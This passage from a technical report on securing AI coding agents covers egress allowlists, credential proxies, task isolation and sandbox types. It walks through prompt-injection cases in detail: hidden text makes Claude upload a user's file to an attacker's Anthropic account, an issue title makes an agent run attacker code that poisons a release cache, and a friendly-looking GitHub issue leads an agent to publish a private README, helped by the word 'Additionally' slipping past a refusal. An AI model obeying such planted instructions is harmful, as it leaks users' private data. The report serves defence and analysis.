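2. The user adds a document from the internet. It contains instructions in tiny white text, along with a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the files with the help of the document. Claude reads the hidden instructions and follows them.
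4. Claude sends the largest file it can find to Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for Anthropic's customers, and authenticates with the attacker's key. The proxy sees an approved host and lets the request through.
5. The file arrives in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

Cowork never asked for approval. The stolen file included financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a similar attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which resists prompt injection better. In the Opus test, a simulated user who was developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide. This is similar to the work coding agents do every day.

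Cowork largely had two of the three controls in place. It ran Claude's code in a VM and kept the user's credentials in the computer's keychain. The attacker didn't need to steal a key, though, because they had supplied their own. Isolation did limit the damage, because Claude could read only the folder the user had connected.

### Permission for everything a host offers

Anthropic had thought of its list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", which permits every function the host offers. Cowork needs api.anthropic.com to reach its model, but allowing that host also allowed uploads to anyone's Anthropic account.

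Anthropic couldn't remove api.anthropic.com from the list of allowed destinations, so it added a proxy that decrypts traffic to that host and passes only requests carrying the VM's session token, which blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sandbox. Anthropic put the check inside the VM because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one made by any other customer's program. Rehberger had suggested a similar fix in October, in which the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

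Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that the repair covers only that one host. The list also included GitHub and the Python and npm registries, and the proxy passed their traffic without decrypting it. Pluto says the proxy runs on the host computer, whereas Anthropic says it runs inside the VM, where an attacker who gained full control of the VM could tamper with it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, new Cowork tasks on individual plans now run in Anthropic's cloud, where the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass the egress proxy.

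The system for testing coding agents in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) restricts which of the model provider's functions an agent can use, as well as which account. A relay adds the provider's key to the agent's requests and, by default, forwards only those that call the model. This blocks the provider's file storage, where one run could leave something for another, and tools the provider runs itself, such as web search, whose traffic would bypass the sandbox's proxy. Checking only the session token would stop theft through a stranger's account but would leave the shared storage open.

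### Code hosts and package registries

Most coding agents need a code host and a package registry, where almost anyone can open an account and publish. Formal warns that credentials can leave through an npm package or a GitHub gist, a short text that any user can post. The Nx malware posted the data it stole publicly on GitHub. Docker says that allowing github.com permits access to anything on it, including content written by other users, so the agent can also take in instructions from strangers.

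Anthropic's repair would work less well for GitHub. A credential proxy that overwrites the authorization header, as Docker's does, should replace an attacker's token with the developer's, so a compromised session could act only as the developer. But GitHub users can comment on strangers' public repositories, so the session could still post a secret where an attacker could read it. Preventing this would also require a developer token with narrow permissions or a proxy that limits requests to certain paths. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot agent accepts rules for specific URL paths as well as whole domains.

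Another option is to allow only requests that read data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that Codex's cloud tasks have no internet access by default after setup, and that customers who turn it on can restrict it to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods. This restriction would have blocked the Cowork upload, but it also blocks Git from cloning or pushing over HTTPS. A program can still leak data by putting it in the address it asks to read.

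Setup scripts in Codex run with full internet access, so a malicious installation script would have it too. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which presents an AI model trained on coding tasks, describes a proxy with separate rules for setup and for the agent. Before the agent's first command, the proxy switches to the agent's rules and closes every connection opened under the setup rules.

Package registries can leak data, even though they look safer than code hosts because an agent normally only downloads from them. Ghosh notes that some servers fetch material on a caller's behalf, as the public proxy for Go packages does, and can relay data from the sandbox to someone else. *Avalon-M1* reports that the same proxy also serves later versions of the repository that a task asks the model to fix, so the model could download the solution. The paper concludes that access rules have to fit the task as well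 as the host.

An operator can also run its own copy of a registry. The *Beam* developers can direct package requests to internal mirrors or fixed snapshots, although some traffic still reaches the public registries. A read-only mirror lets an agent download packages but not publish them, and a fixed snapshot excludes any malicious release published after it was taken.

None of these rules reliably catches a disguised secret. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested a system that strictly confines coding agents, and the two attacks that still succeeded sent data through channels the rules allowed. Scanning for known patterns catches only careless leaks, because an attacker can encode the data. The paper proposes either tracking data from the moment the agent reads it or never giving one task both sensitive data and a way to send data out.

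The second remedy is hard to apply strictly to a coding agent, because the source code may be sensitive and data can already leave through the connection to the model. The INNOQ developer came fairly close by running long coding tasks in the VM without web search and taking questions that need current information to a browser chatbot with almost no access to data.

### Tools outside the rules

A careful list of allowed destinations can still leave routes open, because some of an agent's tools don't use the sandbox's network. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* says that egress rules don't apply to web search, web fetching or MCP servers. Web fetching can open only search results and addresses the user has shared, which reduces the risk. Pluto Security's *Claude Cowork Security* recommends that companies relying on egress rules turn web search off.

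Claude Code has the same gap. Its sandbox covers shell commands, but its built-in web tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container or VM, so that one boundary covers everything.

### Broken tools and growing lists

Strict egress rules break some software. Most database drivers ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox even when the host is on the allowlist. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, one user's test couldn't reach a trading service, apparently for the same reason.

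Several tools are incompatible with the sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running them outside it, which gives up some of the protection. On macOS these can include GitHub's command-line tool, which then runs with the user's full access and stored credentials. To work with a database, a developer can exclude a single script from the sandbox, but Claude may be able to edit that script, so Anthropic advises reviewing it before each run.

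Lists also tend to grow. OpenAI says that finding the right hosts may take "some trial and error" and offers a preset list of 71 domains, which includes github.com, azure.com and google.com. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* warns that researchers have demonstrated ways to get data out through this list that still work. *Permission Denied* (2026) used a list of 205 domains that was adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web and includes the site for GitHub gists.

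The number of entries is a poor measure of risk, because one entry for github.com lets an agent do more than dozens of entries for sites that only serve downloads. The INNOQ developer needs only 12 entries and rarely changes them, partly because the agents don't search the web. According to Docker's *Policies*, its "Balanced" setting already allows code hosts and registries, while "Locked Down" allows nothing until the developer adds it.

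Claude Code's auto mode avoids some of this growth by opening hosts for one command at a time. Claude names the extra hosts a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and the permission ends when the command does. This keeps the permanent list short, but the network boundary then depends partly on a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. Administrators who don't accept this can lock the list. The *Avalon-M1* developers built a mode that records what a rule would block without blocking it, so an operator can find missing hosts before the rule disrupts anyone's work.

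### Security software that can't see inside

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. EDR software normally can't monitor what happens inside a VM. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams found that it appeared to EDR software as a single opaque process.

Anthropic first offered event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, which it concedes are not the same as live monitoring. A beta version for macOS and Windows now also lets a company run its EDR sensor inside the VM. This restores much of the visibility, though an attacker who controlled the VM could try to disable the sensor. The beta doesn't cover Cowork sessions in Anthropic's cloud.

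Logs may not reveal a theft either. Anthropic points out that after a successful prompt injection, the log shows only an authorised API call that worked. Logs can also expose data. Pluto found that Cowork kept complete records of its tool use on the user's computer, in files that any local program could read.

### Testing the boundary

In 2026, AI laboratories reported that models had accessed external systems where network limits were missing or incomplete. Ghosh cites one such case at OpenAI. Operators should therefore test a boundary before relying on it.

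A sandbox may not be running. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless someone has changed that default. Anthropic provides test commands and tells users to have Claude run them, because commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox. The INNOQ developer tested the VM with the proxy settings removed, to check that programs couldn't bypass the proxy. The firewall rules later turned out to disappear whenever the VM restarted, so the developer added a service that reloads them and a flashing terminal warning if this fails.

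The proxy's code needs testing too, because it processes whatever hostile programs send it. Ghosh fed malformed input to the parts of *Tracekit Box* that handle untrusted data and found nine problems, all since fixed.

Cowork's list of allowed destinations would have passed a test that only tried forbidden hosts. To find the leak, a tester would have had to try uploading a file to an allowed host with a key from someone else's account.

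## The Cline release compromise: one agent task reaching another

Egress control limits what a compromised session can send out, but the session can still leave files that another task later runs. In early 2026 this weakness affected Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. An automated job that sorted incoming issues shared a file cache with the job that published new versions, so anyone with a GitHub account could have reached the publishing credentials by opening an issue.

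Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it to Cline. Someone else later used one of Cline's credentials to publish an unauthorised release. That person probably got the credential by exploiting the weakness Khan had found, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

### Instructions in an issue title

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a GitHub Actions workflow, an automated job in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that the workflow accepted issues from any GitHub user and let Claude run shell commands.

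The workflow pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes tests of this on a copy of the repository, using a title that looked like an error message and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Claude did so in every test, and the package's installation script ran before Claude could inspect it.

Other projects also pass strangers' text to agents in this way. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examines 1,033 AI-assisted actions, the building blocks of such workflows, to find where outside text can enter a prompt.

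The sorting job had little access of its own. It could read the repository and edit issues but couldn't push code, and the only secret directly exposed was the key it used to call Claude.

### From sorting issues to publishing releases

GitHub can save downloaded packages and other files in a cache so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. As GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains, jobs share a cache according to the branch they run on, whatever their purpose. Cline's sorting job and its nightly release job both ran on the main branch. Khan worked out how an attacker could get from one to the other:

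1. The attacker opens an issue whose title makes Claude run the attacker's code.
2. The code fills the cache with junk. A job can't overwrite existing entries, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones once a repository exceeds 10 GB.
3. The code saves malicious files under the names that the nightly job will look for.
4. At about 2 am UTC, the nightly job restores these files and runs them. This job holds the tokens for publishing to npm and to two marketplaces for editor extensions.

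Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository. The other steps relied on a technique Khan had already used to demonstrate weaknesses in other projects. Cline's post-mortem describes the same route.

The nightly tokens also worked for production releases. The two marketplaces tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension, and on npm Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but a thief with a nightly token could publish one without it.

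### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without a substantive reply, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But it deleted the wrong npm token, and because npm's management page showed no active tokens, Cline thought it had finished. The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan they had working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all of them.

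At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records the same date and time. Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 am and deprecated the bad one at 11:30 am, about eight hours after its release. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for StepSecurity, reports approximately 4,000 downloads. The number of affected machines may be lower, because one machine can download a package several times. Cline's editor extensions, which have far more users, were not affected.

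The only change in version 2.3.0 was a script that installed OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant. Cline calls this harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. Likhith considers it dangerous because OpenClaw has broad access to the machine it runs on, and cites a critical flaw in older versions of OpenClaw. The script installed the latest version, which should have included the fix, so the harm was probably small. But the same token could have published malware that stole credentials, as the infected Nx packages did.

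Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, investigated who was responsible. On 28 January, twelve days before Khan went public, an account whose name resembled that of GitHub's own automation opened an issue in Cline's repository. The issue's title closely followed one Khan had used in a test repository that was public at the time. Khan separately found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February.

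Bargury concludes that the person behind this account stole the token and published the release, probably to demonstrate the weakness. The copied title is good evidence that someone tried to exploit the weakness. The theft is less certain, because the attacker's main script is no longer available, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method "has not been publicly confirmed".

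According to Likhith, earlier releases of the tool had used trusted publishing, which needs no stored token. That didn't help while npm still accepted an old token. Cline now publishes only through trusted publishing and tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working.

### What task isolation has to separate

The sorting job ran on a temporary machine, so it would have passed a check that tested only whether each task had its own machine. Task isolation has to cover six things.

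| | What isolation requires | What happened at Cline |
|---|---|---|
| **Files** | A separate copy of the project, with no access to other tasks' files | Worked: the sorting job couldn't change the repository |
| **Caches** | No cache that a less trusted task can write to | Failed: the sorting job could plant files for the release job |
| **Credentials** | Only those the task needs, with no wider permissions | Partly failed: the sorting job had no publishing tokens, but the nightly job's tokens could publish production releases |
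| **Network rules** | A separate list of allowed hosts for each task | Apparently absent: Khan's example script sends the job's Claude key to an outside server |
| **Memory between sessions** | No notes, instructions or settings that another task can change | No known role |
| **Lifetime** | Everything the task could write to ends with it, and so do its credentials | Partly failed: the machine was temporary, but the cache and the npm token lasted longer |

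The shared cache linked the two jobs, and this kind of failure doesn't require an AI agent. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* (2026) describes how attackers used a shared cache to reach the release job of the TanStack packages in May 2026. The first job's permissions restricted its access to GitHub's API but not what it could write to the cache. At Cline, the agent made it easier to get in because an outsider only had to write a sentence.

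A credential firewall could have prevented the theft, as with Nx's publishing token, but it might not have prevented an unauthorised release while the job ran. Khan's advice to give nightly releases their own package names and credentials would have kept such a release away from ordinary users. An outbound-only rule would have made no difference, because the attack didn't need an inbound connection.

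Agent memory had no known role in the Cline compromise, but it can connect tasks as a cache can. For example, Docker Sandboxes can share a store of skills (instructions and scripts for agents) among several sandboxes. Docker warns that a sandbox with write access can change what an agent in another sandbox later uses, even if that other sandbox has read-only access. Docker's page lists the default as read-only in one place and read-write in another, so users should check their own setting.

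Eclipse Enclave, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, keeps logins, history and configuration when a session restarts, which makes it easier to resume unfinished work. But if a developer resumes the session for a different task, anything an attacker added to the configuration is still there.

### From working copies to virtual machines

Developers who run several agents at once often give each one a Git worktree, a separate working copy of the same repository. This stops the agents from overwriting each other's files, but it provides no security by itself. According to Git's documentation, a linked worktree shares everything with the main repository except a few files, such as the record of which branch it is on. Git hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically, are shared, so an agent in one worktree could plant a script that runs in another. The agent can also read any file outside its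 worktree that the user can read. Collabnix's *Reviewing agent changes*, a community workshop, says that a separate branch gives reviewers a clean set of changes but does not protect against malicious writes.

Limits on an agent provide protection only if its code can't bypass them. The stronger options differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls files, memory and hardware.

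| Method | What separates the task | What an attacker has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Git worktree** | A different folder and branch | Nothing |
| **Container** | Its own view of files, processes and the network, on the host's kernel | The host's kernel or a careless setting |
| **Container with its own kernel layer** | A program such as gVisor, which handles most requests meant for the host's kernel | The extra layer, then the limits around it |
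| **Small virtual machine (microVM)** | Its own kernel and a minimal set of simulated hardware | The software that runs the virtual machine |
| **Full virtual machine** | Its own kernel and a fuller set of simulated hardware | The same kind of software, usually with more features to attack |

NVIDIA recommends full virtualization, which includes microVMs, because coding agents run arbitrary code and a flaw in a shared kernel could give that code control of the whole computer. It ranks gVisor above ordinary containers but says gVisor's guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for macOS, notes that Amazon runs its customers' untrusted code in microVMs. Its comparison of microVMs with macOS's built-in sandbox, which enforces rules inside the shared kernel, is more cautious because the result depends on the kind of attack.

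Measurements show that a product's category alone doesn't determine how safe it is. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five products on the same machine with default settings. They counted how many of 28 checks revealed details of the host, and how many of 14 system features used in past attacks were reachable from inside the sandbox.

| Type | Product | Checks that revealed host details | Attack-related features within reach |
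|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Daytona | 10 | 11 |
| Own kernel layer | gVisor | 2 | 5 |
| MicroVM | E2B | 0 | 7 |
| MicroVM | microsandbox | 0 | 11 |
| MicroVM | Arrakis | 1 | 12 |

Some microVMs do no better than the container in the last column, but that column shows whether code can reach a feature, not whether it can escape. An attack on the kernel normally gives control of only the sandbox's own kernel in a microVM, but it can give control of the host's kernel in a container. Daytona's result also reflects its use of a privileged mode for containers, which turns off some of Docker's usual protections.

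Security also depends on updates. At the time of the study, the default self-hosted version of E2B had gone 399 days without updating its virtual machine software. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. They assume that one operator runs untrusted code on its own machine, so they didn't test whether one customer's sandbox could attack another's.

None of these boundaries would have stopped the attack at Cline, because the malicious files would have moved from one job to the other through GitHub's cache without escaping from either machine.

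### Two hundred tasks in one environment

An illustrative calculation shows how sharing spreads the risk. Suppose 200 tasks run one after another in the same environment, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of compromise. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is:

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

Each task has an 18% chance of exposure if an attacker in any one task can reach all the others, and a 0.1% chance if every task runs in a separate environment.

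Isolation limits how many tasks attackers can reach after the first compromise, but it doesn't make that compromise less likely. In both arrangements, attackers directly take over an average of 0.2 tasks out of 200. The expected number of exposed tasks is about 36 in the shared environment and 0.2 with separate environments.

The 18% figure assumes an attacker can reach both earlier and later tasks. Earlier tasks are exposed if they left behind source code or credentials. If only the compromised task and later ones are at risk, the average chance of exposure is about 9%, which is still more than 90 times the figure for separate environments.

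The assumption that tasks are independent also matters, because one malicious file in a repository can compromise every task that reads it, even if each task runs in its own sandbox. Isolation helps most when tasks differ in what they read and what they can do, as at Cline, where one job read text from strangers and the other could publish software.

### Files that trusted tools later run

An agent's work is useful only if it eventually leaves the sandbox. Isolation fails when a trusted program runs or acts on something that an untrusted task wrote. The remedy is to treat everything an agent produces as untrusted until someone has reviewed it.

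Docker's *Isolation layers* lists many files that an agent can change and that run code during normal development. Git hooks can run when a developer commits, build files when they install or compile the project, and editor settings when they open it. Workflow files can run on GitHub's machines after a push, and an agent's settings can contain commands for the next session. Docker therefore tells users to treat changed files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. Git hooks need a separate check because they don't appear in Git's normal list of changes.

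Programs in a local Docker sandbox can still place text on the host's clipboard, so Docker advises checking the clipboard before pasting.

How the sandbox accesses the project determines when the developer can review changes. With a direct mount, the agent edits the developer's own files, so changes appear on the host immediately. In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on a private copy, and its changes reach the host only when the developer fetches them. Clone mode doesn't keep the project's secrets from the agent, which can still read the original folder, including any password files that Git ignores.

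Terok, the open-source environment that Vyskočil and colleagues built, gives each task its own Git repository on the host, which stands in for the project's real one. The agent can commit and push there without supervision, and the user decides what to forward to the project. The user reviews the result once instead of approving many single steps, which should reduce approval fatigue. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that the review is still a burden and that deliberately hidden malicious code is hard to spot.

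NVIDIA recommends that agents never be able to change hooks, tool server settings or instruction files, even with the user's approval. These files often take effect outside the sandbox, and a malicious one committed to a repository can affect everyone who clones it. If a task requires editing one of these files, NVIDIA wants the developer to make the change by hand.

Automated jobs need the same caution, because a later script may use an agent's answer without anyone reading it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* treats this as a separate pattern, in which the attacker influences the agent's output and the script acts on it. Removing the agent's shell access, as Khan recommended for Cline, doesn't prevent this if the script uses the output without checking it.

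### The cost of starting clean

Reviewing Cline's cache would not have worked because nobody reads thousands of downloaded package files before each nightly release. The alternative is to discard the cached files and download the packages again. Cline has removed caching from every job that handles publishing credentials. Khan argues that a release build should put integrity ahead of saving a few minutes, and GitHub's security guidance also advises against caches in release jobs.

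Creating the sandbox itself takes little time. Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code now what* gives start-up times of about 90 milliseconds for Daytona's containers and 150 milliseconds for E2B's microVMs. NVIDIA says virtualization overhead is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

The main drawback is having to prepare the environment again, by installing packages, compiling code and loading test data. If this takes three minutes each time, 200 tasks need ten extra hours of machine time. The agent also loses any useful notes it made about the project.

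A team can reduce this overhead by rebuilding less often. In the earlier example, rebuilding the environment after every 50 tasks would lower the chance of exposure from 18% to about 5%, and rebuilding after every ten would lower it to about 1%. NVIDIA gives weekly rebuilding as an example for virtual machines. Periodic rebuilding is a reasonable compromise for similar tasks in one project, but jobs with very different permissions should not share an environment even for a day.

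A prepared template usually works better. Docker's *Workflow patterns* recommends packaging repeated setup so that each new sandbox starts with the tools already installed. Tasks can then read the same files while keeping their writes separate. The template needs regular updates, and only a trusted process should build it, because a malicious package in it would reach every sandbox made from it.

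GitHub applied the same principle to its caches in June 2026. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (GitHub, 2026) announced that jobs outsiders can trigger can no longer write to the main branch's cache. Cline's sorting job appears to fit this description, so the change would probably have blocked the route from it to the release job, but not the prompt injection or the theft of the Claude key. Affected jobs still run but don't save files to the cache, so a project that wants to keep the speed advantage needs a separate trusted job to fill it. Untrusted jobs can still read the cache, so GitHub warns against keeping secrets in it.

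## GitHub Agentic Workflows: the controls combined, and a leak that got through

Cline's sorting job let an outsider's issue title steer an agent that could run shell commands. GitHub Agentic Workflows automates similar work, such as sorting issues, investigating failed tests and updating documentation, but with much stronger protection. It keeps credentials outside the agent's container, filters the agent's network traffic and normally gives each job a new machine. The agent can only propose changes, which a separate job carries out. Even so, in July 2026 Noma Security got one of its agents to publish the contents of a private repository.

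GitHub began previewing the system in February 2026 and announced the public preview on 11 June. Developers describe a task in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns it into a GitHub Actions workflow. They can choose from several coding agents, including Copilot, Claude and Codex.

### From an issue to a pull request

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. In an ordinary Actions job, everything runs with the same access, so a hijacked agent could read other programs' credentials. Agentic Workflows divides the work among containers and jobs with different permissions.

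Suppose a user reports a bug and a workflow asks the agent to fix it. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages:

1. **Compiling.** Before any run, the compiler checks the workflow file. Its strict mode refuses to give the agent write permissions and rejects wildcards in the list of allowed hosts.
2. **Cleaning the issue.** When the issue triggers a run, the first jobs check who triggered it and clean the text. They remove links to unapproved sites, neutralise HTML tags and cut very long text. Instructions in plain English pass through unchanged.
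3. **Reading.** The agent starts in its container with read-only access. To read code or issues, it calls GitHub's MCP server, which runs in another container behind a gateway that holds the GitHub token. The agent's requests to its model go through a proxy that holds the model key.
4. **Proposing.** The agent edits its own copy of the code, runs the tests and asks for a pull request. A component called safe outputs saves the request and the code changes as files. Nothing on GitHub has changed yet.
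5. **Checking.** After the agent finishes, fixed filters limit the number and kind of changes and remove secrets. A second AI agent, which has no write access, looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations.
6. **Applying.** A separate job with write permission creates the pull request, which a developer can review as usual.

Separating proposals from actions limits a compromised session more than a credential proxy does. Docker's proxy still lets a compromised session use the GitHub token, for example to delete a branch. In GitHub's system, the agent's GitHub tools are read-only, so a compromised session can only add requests to a list. The workflow's author decides which kinds of request to accept and how many, for example at most three pull requests per run.

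The job that applies the changes will carry out anything that passes the checks. The second agent normally uses the same AI engine as the first, so text that misleads one may well mislead the other. Workflow authors can also have a suspicious result trigger a warning instead of blocking the change. A pull request in GitHub's own repository has such a warning, which gives only "agent_failure" as the reason.

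GitHub aims to give agents no access to secrets, but whether it succeeds depends partly on the machine they run on. Some agents need the software installed on the runner's machine, and GitHub offers a mode that gives them access to that software and to the machine's home directory. GitHub's hosted runners are new for each job, so their home directories should contain little of value, but a company's own runner might have SSH or cloud keys there.

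### The firewall's three enforcement points

The agent firewall controls which hosts the agent can contact. Its documentation, a separate page that is also called *Security Architecture*, describes three places where it enforces the rules:

- **In the agent's container**, network rules redirect all web traffic to a proxy, even from programs that ignore the proxy settings. The container then gives up the privilege it would need to change these rules.
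- **At the proxy**, a standard program called Squid compares the requested host name with a list of blocked hosts and then a list of allowed ones. It refuses anything on neither list. By default, it doesn't decrypt the traffic.
- **On the host machine**, firewall rules drop all traffic from the containers unless it is going to the proxy or a trusted name server. These rules also cover any extra containers the agent starts.

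GitHub designed the firewall so that a broken part blocks traffic instead of letting it through. There is one exception:

| What goes wrong | What happens to the agent's traffic |
|---|---|
| The proxy crashes or hangs | Connections time out |
| The container's redirect rules don't load | Traffic tries to leave directly, and the host's rules drop it |
| The agent's container crashes | There is no traffic |
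| The name servers can't be reached | The agent can't look up any host |
| Someone with root access removes the host's rules | Traffic leaves unfiltered |

GitHub places this last failure outside its threat model, which assumes a trusted host and an untrusted agent. An attacker with root access (full administrator control) on the host could already read its secrets and change its code, so the firewall would make little difference. GitHub also notes that its runners are temporary and that each job sets the rules up again. That is less reassuring for a company whose own runner stays on between jobs, because an attacker with root could leave behind a program that removes the rules every time.

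The documentation also states that an attacker must defeat all three enforcement points to steal data. That claim is too strong, because the host's rules let the proxy connect anywhere, so one wrong decision by the proxy would be enough. The table covers parts that stop working, but not a proxy that keeps running and approves the wrong host.

Name lookups leave another gap. The firewall blocks lookups sent directly to an attacker's name server but allows those sent to Google's. If a program sends Google's server a lookup for a name under the attacker's domain, Google's server has to query the attacker's server for the answer, and that query carries any data hidden in the name.

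### GitLost

Noma found a leak that needed no flaw in the firewall, and named it GitLost. Its report, which MrGuvernment, in *GitLost*, copied to a hardware forum, describes a workflow that did four things:

- started when someone assigned an issue
- read the issue's title and text
- posted a comment in reply
- had read access to other repositories in the organization, including private ones

The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written as a friendly note from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the note, which listed three items. The first concerned the colour of a login page, the second asked what the public repository's README said, and the third asked for a private repository's README. The agent fetched both READMEs and posted their contents in a public comment.

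The private file was a short test README. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories, so the test didn't expose anyone else's data. But the agent could have published a more sensitive file in the same way.

Noma reports that GitHub's guardrails failed when the researchers put the word "Additionally" before the request for the private file. According to Expert Insights, the model refused the request without the word but treated it as part of the existing task with it. Noma tried several variations and doesn't give success rates, so the word's effect is uncertain. The second agent's check didn't stop the comment either.

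### The settings that made it possible

SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights calls the workflow misconfigured. There is a good case for the second description because, according to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workflow can't read other repositories by default. The owner has to create an access token that covers them and add it to the workflow.

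Several developers made this objection on Noma's test issue. One pointed out that the researchers had created the token, given it access to private repositories and handed it to an agent. Another quoted GitHub's advice to grant access only to the repositories a task needs.

mcp.directory replies that a demonstration always has to set up the conditions it tests, and that what matters is how many organizations have a similar setup. It suspects that more do than security teams have checked, since one token for the whole organization is convenient, but it has no figures. GitHub's defaults offer little help once such a token exists. Unless the author restricts the agent to certain repositories, the setting for this allows every repository the token covers.

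Another default should have made the attack harder. GitHub ranks text by how much it trusts the author, and its *integrity filter* removes anything below a chosen level before the agent's GitHub tools return it. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) shows that in March, four months before GitLost, the default level for public repositories became "approved", which covers text from the project's owners, members and collaborators, but not from strangers.

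Noma says anyone who could open an issue could have carried out the attack, but its test is weaker evidence for that than for the leak itself. The configuration that mcp.directory reproduces includes the filter but sets its level only when the workflow runs. Noma also owned the repositories, and the filter would have let through an issue from an owner's account. The filter applies to what the agent fetches through its tools, so a stranger's issue might still have got through if, for example, the workflow copied its text directly into the agent's prompt.

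### What GitHub changed

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported shortly afterwards that GitHub had not changed the code or added the warning Noma had proposed about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub did not answer The Register's request for comment.

On 12 July, GitHub merged a pull request that lets workflow authors allow data to flow from private to public repositories. Such an exemption would be needed only if the gateway could otherwise block these flows, and according to the pull request, the gateway's specification already included the relevant settings. A follow-up proposal would make strict mode reject a general exemption and accept only a list of named tool servers.

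Neither pull request mentions GitLost. GitHub announced in March that it would add rules based on whether a repository is public or private, so the work may have started earlier. The new setting addresses the right problem because it concerns where private data goes rather than how a request is worded.

### No stolen key and no forbidden host

The attacker in GitLost didn't get a credential to use later, because the GitHub token stayed in the gateway. The gateway acted as a confused deputy, using the token to fetch a README for the attacker. But the leaked text was published, so the owner couldn't revoke it as they could a stolen token. Any password in the README would have leaked too.

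The firewall had nothing to block, because the agent read the private file through an approved tool and never contacted the attacker. The trusted job posted the comment from outside the agent's container, and the attacker only had to open the issue's web page to read it.

The run also left no files for later tasks to pick up. But its token gave it access to a project unrelated to the issue, so Noma's workflow did not fully isolate the task.

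The checks on the agent's proposals also missed the leak. The agent proposed one comment, which the workflow allowed. mcp.directory found nothing in the configuration that checked whether the comment contained text from another repository. Filters for passwords and keys would not flag an ordinary README. The second agent receives the proposals and the task's context but not the repositories, so it can't look up where a sentence came from.

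### Private data, strangers' text and a way to publish

An almost identical attack had appeared in May 2025. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner placed instructions in a public issue that made an agent collect information from a user's private repositories and put it in a public pull request. The attack relied on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

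GitHub now uses the same term on the project's home page, where it claims to "cut every leg" of the combination. The page's diagram defines private data as secrets and credentials, which the sandbox keeps from the agent. GitLost leaked a file that the agent had permission to read, not a secret or credential.

Taking away any one of the three abilities stops the attack, but each is useful for some real tasks.

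**Without private data**, the agent may still obey the stranger, but it has nothing confidential to publish. The simplest way to ensure this is to give the workflow access only to the public repository it runs in. The agent then can't search private code for the cause of a publicly reported bug. This restriction can also rule out work across repositories. GitHub describes how the team behind Aspire, a Microsoft toolkit for developers, uses an agent to turn merged product changes into pull requests for the documentation. To do the same, a company with private code and public documentation would need an agent that can read the code and write to the documentation.

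**Without strangers' text**, outsiders can't give the agent instructions. The documentation task could continue, because developers have already reviewed the merged changes. Work entirely inside a company could continue too. But an agent that sees only approved text can't sort new issues from the public, which is one of the system's main uses. GitHub recommends a lower trust level for sorting community issues and no minimum for detecting spam.

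A maintainer can let the agent read a stranger's issue by adding a label. This keeps the agent useful, but someone has to read the issue first and could miss an attack, since GitLost's note looked harmless. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* also warns that the filter would trust malicious comments posted from a maintainer's hijacked account.

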